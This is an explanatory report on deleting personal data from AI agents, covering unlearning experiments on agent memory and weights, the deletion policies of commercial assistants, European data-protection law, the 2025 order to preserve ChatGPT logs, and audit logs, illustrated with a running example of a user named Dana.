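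The agent therefore needed a wider search more than it needed permission to delete more. On a subset of 144 secrets, with DeepSeek and single-turn retrieval, deleting ten of twenty candidates left 52.1% of the secrets recoverable. Deleting all twenty lowered that only to 50.7%, but choosing ten from sixty lowered it to 39.6%. Across all the settings tested on this subset, residual recovery in percent closely followed

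$$\text{Residual recovery}\approx 13\,(8.2-k),$$

where $k$ is the average number of supporting turns deleted. Four deletions would leave about 55% of secrets recoverable, although four well-chosen ones would have removed nearly all of them. The cleanup methods picked turns one by one for their relevance, without checking whether the deletions together broke every combination.

Zhang and colleagues suggest searching for related records by name instead of by wording. Every turn in the Arden example mentions Ravi, Nina or the firm, so a search that started from those names could find them all. They haven't tested this. It would also bring up many unrelated records, and the existing cleanup already deletes plenty of those. In the three designs that write summaries or rewritten accounts, more than six of the ten turns it chose had nothing to do with the secret. Deleting unrelated records, such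 as an anniversary booking, may cause problems of its own, but the team didn't measure how well the agents worked afterwards.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) found the same kind of residue in a much simpler system. Limited memory language models learn during training to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them, so an operator can delete a fact by deleting its entry. Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 deletion tests on one such model, using 13 databases and six ways of phrasing each question. The model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests when the database was switched off. When it was on, the rate ranged from 0.7% for the model's public database to 13.6% for databases the team had filled with related entries.

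The related entries supplied the answers. For example, after an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States was deleted, the search returned another entry giving it as the seat of the US government. The 13.6% is also substantial given that the model had answered only about 33% of those questions correctly before the deletion.

This residue doesn't mean the deletion failed in Saleh and colleagues' sense, because the entry was gone and the weights held almost nothing, so a system that had never stored the entry would probably have given the same answers. Some of those answers were right by luck. If a question about the 47th president retrieves an entry about the 45th, "Donald Trump" is still correct. The search was set to return its closest match even when nothing was similar enough, which probably made such luck more common. The model had only 382 million parameters,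 so the low leakage from its weights may not carry over to a large general model.

### Backflow between memory and weights

Most agents use models that do memorise facts. Suppose the company trains its model on Dana's conversations and later deletes all her records. The model might still mention Harrow Pike in a reply, and the WRITE step would then store the reply as a new record. If the company cleans only the weights, later training on the agent's records could put the name back into them. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "backflow". Faulty rules can return after deletion in much the same way.

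Synchronized Backflow Unlearning cleans the memory before updating the weights, so that the update doesn't draw on the deleted records. It keeps a graph linking each raw record to the summaries, reflections and other entries made from it. When a deletion request arrives, the software adds the targeted records to a blocklist, which immediately keeps them out of search results. It then follows the graph to handle the derived entries, and deletes the original records and their embeddings.

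Next, it trains the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda T^2L_{\text{forget}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The second measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from those of a model with random weights, so reducing it makes the predictions on that set less certain. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting, and the temperature $T$ evens out the probabilities before the comparison.

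Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. These are the results when it had to forget 100 medical exam questions. The last column is the AUC of a membership test, for which 0.5 means chance:

| What the operator cleans | Forgotten questions | Unseen questions | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
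| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both gave the best results, but updating the weights accounted for most of the change in accuracy. Before unlearning, the model did no better on the questions it had to forget than on unseen ones, so there was little sign that it had memorised them. Afterwards, it scored almost 20 points lower on them. A model that had never seen them would presumably have scored about 91%, so the drop is larger than forgetting alone would explain and could reveal which questions someone had asked to remove.

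The tests of memory gave clearer results. When memory was used, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14%, and accuracy on the retained ones rose from 54% to 56%. In a short test, an agent stored, retrieved and then deleted records, and searches no longer returned the deleted ones. But the test ended soon after the deletion, so it hardly measures backflow, which could take weeks of use to appear.

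The treatment of derived records also has a flaw. The paper's formal rule removes everything that the software can reach from a deleted record:

$$\text{Dep}(D_F)=\{v : \text{some } m\in D_F \text{ leads to } v \text{ in the graph}\}.$$

Here $D_F$ is the set of deleted records and $v$ is any derived entry. The implementation instead counts how many sources support each shared entry, lowers the count when one of them disappears, and removes the entry only when the count reaches zero.

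Suppose the agent wrote "Dana works at Harrow Pike and prefers window seats" from two sources, the March conversation and a later message about seats. Deleting the conversation lowers the source count from two to one, so the implementation keeps the whole sentence, including the employer. The formal rule removes the whole sentence, including the seat preference. Dana wants neither result. The software should rewrite the sentence from the message about seats alone, as Saleh and colleagues do with shared summaries, but it can do so only if the agent still has that message.

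The blocklist has a similar gap. It holds the identifiers of deleted records, so if the model mentions Harrow Pike again and the agent stores the reply under a new identifier, the blocklist won't catch it. At least one set of the reported scores is also probably a mistake. In a comparison with rebuilding the memory from scratch, the method's scores for 100 forgotten questions are identical to its scores for 1,000 in another table, down to the error margins.

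### Tools and learned skills

An agent can also look up what it has forgotten. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, introduced AUBench, which tests weights, memory and tools together. They took models that had unlearned ten of TOFU's fictitious authors and gave them an external memory, a search tool over a fixed set of web pages, or both. One of the unlearning methods, KL, combines gradient ascent with a term that holds the model's predictions on retained text close to the original's. These are the F1 scores for Qwen3-8B:

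| System | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| After KL unlearning | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| With memory | 30.1% | 48.8% |
| With search | 14.9% | 18.7% |
| With memory and search | 36.9% | 63.0% |

The score on the forget set more than doubled in the full agent. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise with memory to the agent regaining access to the forgotten facts. However, according to a note under one of the paper's figures, neither the memory nor the profiles behind the search tool contained any record of the forgotten subject. Elsewhere, the paper describes a set of web pages with records for all 200 authors.

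If the note is right, memory can't have restored the facts, and it probably helped the model write better answers in general. The much larger rise on the retain set fits this explanation. If the note is wrong, the result shows only that an agent can read records that nobody deleted. Search can't explain the rise, because the full agent called the search tool on only 0.5% of the forget-set questions.

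F1 is also a poor measure here, because any words an answer shares with the reference raise the score. In one example, a reply about the wrong author's childhood still scored 16.9%. The 16.8% score after unlearning could therefore reflect almost no knowledge.

In all five combinations of model and unlearning method other than KL on Qwen, the full agent scored lower on the forget set than the model alone did. The lower scores may not reflect better forgetting, because all three Llama agents also got worse on the retain set, and one Qwen agent left 30% of the forget-set questions blank. AUBench shows that a model's forgetting score doesn't predict the agent's, but it doesn't identify the cause.

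Unlearning can target facts or the skill of using a tool. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, which trains a model to respond to requests for a deleted tool as if it had never been trained to use tools. When ToolDelete removed 20% of the tools from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score on tasks needing those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7. Its score on the remaining tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3.

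Unlearning a skill would rarely be the right way to handle a request like Dana's. If her agent can query Harrow Pike's payroll system, the operator can revoke its login immediately, and the agent's skill at using such systems does no harm without access. Neither revoking the login nor unlearning the skill removes a payslip that the agent has already downloaded. Unlearning a skill makes more sense when the operator plans to release the weights and won't control what tools other people connect to them.

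### Carrying out and testing a deletion

The first step is to settle what Dana wants removed. If she means only what she told the agent, the software can follow provenance links to everything derived from it. Xu and colleagues add that the operator must deal with anything that could restore those records, such as an old backup of the memory. If she wants to stop anyone from inferring her employer, the software also has to look for independent evidence of it. It should then show her the candidates for deletion, because only she knows whether she would rather keep Priya's contact card.

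The software can then delete the records derived only from the targeted ones and rewrite those that also have other sources. It should finish this before deleting the links. If the company trained a model on her conversations, it also needs to retrain the model or apply unlearning to its weights.

The agent must also be prevented from storing the fact again. Saleh and colleagues do this by keeping a keyed fingerprint of the deleted value, which nobody can use to recover the value without the key, and comparing each proposed record with it. This blocked every attempt to store the code again, but had no effect on whether a first question could recover the code from a surviving summary. In one set, Qwen had recovered the code for 76 users. A fresh session revealed it again for 64 of them when it had not been stored again, and for all 76 when it had. With the other two models, storing the code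 again made much less difference.

A filter of this kind is easy to get past because it catches only exact matches. Both "harrow pike" in lower case and "the firm Priya manages" have different fingerprints from "Harrow Pike". Catching paraphrases would take a model that is given the name to look for, which means keeping the name somewhere. Dana might also mention Harrow Pike herself in January, when she needs a reference, so the operator needs a rule for when the agent may store the name again.

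Testing should cover the whole system. The operator can compare the agent with a copy that never received the information, inspect full replies as well as scores, and give the model the surviving records directly in case its search has missed them. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after further training, rebuilding search indexes or restoring copies, since any of these could bring the information back. They also want operators to report the routes they couldn't test. If a request covers ten routes and the operator tests eight and finds that seven pass, the operator should report that 80% of the ten routes were tested and 70% passed, rather than leave out the two untested routes and claim an 88% pass rate.

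An agent that passes every test may still find the fact again later. If Dana's page on a networking site still lists Harrow Pike, an agent with web access can read it. The operator could forbid searches about her past jobs, but that would restrict what the agent does without erasing anything.

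## What products, surveys and regulators show

The researchers who audited deletion could inspect every record their agents held. Dana can't do that with a commercial assistant, so she has to rely on its settings and on what the company publishes. Help pages and privacy notices show the company's stated policy, but not whether a record has left its servers. They are better evidence of what deletion misses, because a company has little reason to say it keeps copies if it doesn't.

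### Deletion in commercial assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all remember users between conversations, and Microsoft Foundry provides ready-made memory for developers' agents. Four company documents describe how these features worked in 2026: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Microsoft's *What is memory?*.

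| Product | Size limit | Consolidation | Expiry | What survives deleting a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No separate limit on the chat history it can use | Keeps updating a summary | None for ordinary chats | Memories saved separately |
| Claude | Not stated | Sorts memories into topics during the chat | No fixed period stated | Memories made from the chat |
| Gemini | Not stated | Generates "personalized insights" from chats | Chats after 18 months, unless the user changes this | Saved instructions, and copies that human reviewers have read |
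| Foundry | 10,000 memories per scope, such as one user | A language model merges duplicates and resolves conflicts | Developers can set a default | Not stated |

In ChatGPT, Dana could choose "Don't mention this again" for Harrow Pike. This makes the assistant less likely to bring up the firm but deletes nothing, so it is a weak form of revocation. If she deletes the saved memory, the name remains in the March chat, and if she deletes only the chat, the saved memory may remain. OpenAI tells users to delete both and then check the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The summary isn't a complete list, so ChatGPT may still have information about the firm even if the summary doesn't mention it.

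Deleted information can also come back. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" option clears what the summary shows but keeps the chats. If Dana turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, including one about her old job.

Claude's newer memory, which replaced the older version for most users in 2026, makes it harder to remove everything that came from one conversation. In the older version, deleting a chat also removed it from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the newer one, memories remain after their chats are deleted, and users must delete them individually or reset the whole memory. This suits people who want to clear out old chats without losing useful memories more than it suits Dana, though she can at least read each topic and find the one that names Harrow Pike.

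With Gemini, she would delete the March chat, which Google says stops the assistant from using it for personalization. If she deletes an email that Gemini has drawn on, the change may take days to affect its answers. Deleting her Gemini activity doesn't remove what Gemini has already sent to other apps.

An agent that stored 20 memories a day would take 500 days to reach Foundry's limit of 10,000, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the store would then drop old memories or refuse new ones. Developers can delete individual memories, but Microsoft doesn't say what happens to a deleted fact that the model has already merged into another memory. *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, warns that embeddings, summaries and caches may survive the deletion of a primary record. It recommends removing the record from the search index, deleting it, carrying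 the deletion through to everything derived from it, and verifying the result. These are steps for developers, and the post doesn't show that Foundry does all of them automatically.

Copies also remain for some time after a successful deletion. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*) and may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days (*Memory in ChatGPT*). Anthropic's period for chats on its consumer plans is also 30 days, but up to two years for chats that its safety systems flag (*How long do you store my data?*). If a user has allowed training on her chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of Anthropic's future training, but not out of training runs in progress or models already trained. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if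 the user deletes them, because it has disconnected them from her account.

OpenAI likewise exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. But separating a chat from an account doesn't make it anonymous. If Dana wrote "I'm Dana, and I've just started at Harrow Pike in Leeds", the text still identifies her unless the company also removes those details. The separation may also make the chat harder to delete, because the company can no longer use her account to find it.

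None of these documents reports how often someone can still recover a deleted fact, which the audits measured as residual recovery. They also don't state whether deleting a memory removes every embedding and cached copy made from it.

### What the research covers

In Ding and colleagues' survey of always-on agents, only 66 of the 435 works (15%) dealt with forgetting, compared with 62% for retrieval. The survey began with 97 works and added 338 in fifteen rounds of searching, mainly for papers from 2023 to 2026. Few works dealt with forgetting even though eight of those rounds, which added 171 works, looked specifically for neglected subjects such as deletion and rollback.

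The 15% figure may be an overestimate for research on agent memory as a whole, because the searches favoured neglected subjects. Ding and colleagues caution that the collection isn't a census. A second coder who labelled 236 works without seeing the first labels agreed fairly well on the stages, with a pooled agreement of 0.82.

The count of 66 works also includes those on decay, the most common approach to forgetting according to the survey. Decay doesn't satisfy a deletion request, so fewer than 66 works must deal with actual erasure.

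Users may also not know what there is to delete. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorization. Ding and colleagues also reviewed product documentation and found that companies let users edit memories or switch them off, but rarely show which other memories came from the same source. Dana could delete the entry about Harrow Pike and never learn that the train rule exists.

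### What European law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data if the data have served their purpose, the company held them only by consent, the company processed them unlawfully, or the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. It must also tell anyone to whom it disclosed the data, such as a booking site, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

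The exceptions to erasure cover legal obligations, legal claims, freedom of expression, public health, and archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair. No exception covers keeping data because they help an agent work better. Usefulness can still matter earlier, when deciding whether the data remain necessary for their original purpose.

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, a company may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require, even if nobody asks for deletion. When Dana moves to York in September, the rule about morning trains to Leeds loses its purpose, but a record of her employment there might still help with her tax return. A size limit doesn't take purpose into account, and a memory that never fills up would keep both records indefinitely. An expiry date works better if the developer chooses it for each kind of record. Gemini's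 default of 18 months applies to chats about medical conditions and recipes alike.

These duties apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data in the legal sense, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. But in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data used in training, either directly or by querying the model, is insignificant.

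The Board's position fits the experiments better, since several of them recovered specific facts from weights after unlearning. It also makes the legal question depend partly on technical evidence, which has the limits that studies of verification found. If a model contains personal data and its developer trained it unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase the data concerned. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

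In recommendations from February 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that cost or technical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing an individual's request that concerns a trained model. Where the right does apply, the CNIL said it would consider what solutions were reasonably available to the developer and might allow more time. A company might therefore not have to retrain its model for Dana, but the law may still apply to the model's weights.

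### The French note on agents

In July 2026, the CNIL and CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, addressed AI agents in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), an exploratory note that creates no new duties. The note describes systems in which one agent coordinates several specialised ones. Each agent has a temporary context, which the system deletes when a task ends, and a memory that persists between tasks. Some systems also have a shared memory.

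This makes erasure harder, because a person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it went, or which company is responsible for it. The note gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with her agent. She can't easily check whether the agent's memories still hold what was in the file, and if they do, the agent may keep using it.

CNIL and CIANum suggest giving each agent a separate memory that other agents can't read automatically. Developers could limit the size of these memories, make their contents expire after a set time, or regularly replace old information with new. Separate sessions for different purposes would also stop data from accumulating in one place.

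These measures would reduce how much an agent stores, but they don't guarantee that it deletes the right things. Replacing old information with new would correct the record of Dana's employer, but it could also delete the record of her penicillin allergy, as in the tests of eviction rules. The note also proposes comparing agents' memories to check that they agree, but some component would then need to read all of them, which would partly undo the separation.

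### The order to preserve deleted chats

A court can also forbid a company from deleting data. In 2025, The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. They wanted its chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who used its API. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney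 Stein upheld the order in June.

If Dana had deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history as usual, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate store instead of erasing it within 30 days. The preserved chats didn't automatically go to the publishers, and OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access them.

In October, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI could then resume deleting new data on its normal schedule. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, along with data from accounts that the publishers identified, so the end of the order didn't erase the chats that people had deleted that summer.

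The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an order from a New York court doesn't qualify. Its exception for legal claims isn't limited to those laws, but it applies only as far as the processing is necessary, and most people's chats had nothing to do with newspaper articles. Keeping a sample, or only the chats that mentioned the publishers' work, would have been easier to justify, though the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

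OpenAI and Anthropic both still make exceptions to their deletion periods to meet legal duties. OpenAI's exception overrode the deletion choices of most ChatGPT users for more than four months. Customers with a no-storage agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A company that expects lawsuits can therefore protect its users better by not storing their data than by promising to delete it.

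### Erasure and audit logs

An agent's activity log creates a similar conflict every day. When an agent books the wrong train or pays the wrong person, its operator needs to know what it did and which records it used. CNIL and CIANum recommend that users be able to see, for every task, which personal data and outside services the agent used, which agents took part, and in what order. But a log detailed enough to trace Dana's bookings also shows that she commuted to Leeds. Their note recommends both this traceability and regular deletion, but doesn't explain how to combine them.

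Companies differ in what they log when users change or delete memories. OpenAI temporarily keeps logs of deleted memories, which helps with safety and debugging but delays erasure. Anthropic doesn't log changes that individual members of an organisation make to their memories. This leaves fewer traces, but an employer investigating a mistake can't use a log to check whether someone had removed a memory beforehand.

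The conflict is sharpest in an append-only log, which lets software add entries but never change them. Ding and colleagues conclude that software can't carry out an erasure request on such a log without breaking this rule. That is true if the log contains the personal data themselves, but a log doesn't have to contain them.

Suppose an entry reads "Used record 118, booked the 7:42 to Leeds, paid £23.40". The operator could encrypt the full entry with a key used only for Dana's data and store the encrypted entry outside the permanent log. The log would hold just the time, the tool the agent used, and a digital fingerprint of the entry. If the operator later destroys every copy of the key, the log stays intact and still shows that the agent made a booking that morning, but nobody can read where she was going.

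The fingerprint needs a secret random value that the operator destroys along with the key. Otherwise, someone could guess the entry and check whether the fingerprint matches. If the wording is standard and there are 50 possible trains, 200 possible fares and 1,000 possible record numbers, a computer can easily try all ten million combinations. The remaining details can also reveal information. For example, a booking every weekday from April to September suggests a commute, even without a destination.

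Destroying the key prevents an auditor from judging whether the agent booked the right train. One compromise is to keep the full entry for a limited period, while refunds and disputes are most likely, and let only a few people read it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An assistant that books trains is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its operator would have to choose and justify a period itself. CNIL and CIANum expected the Board and the European Commission to issue joint guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

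The operator also needs a record of the deletion, because the GDPR requires it to show that it complied. An entry such as "Request 5512: 14 records deleted, 10 December" serves that purpose without naming Harrow Pike.
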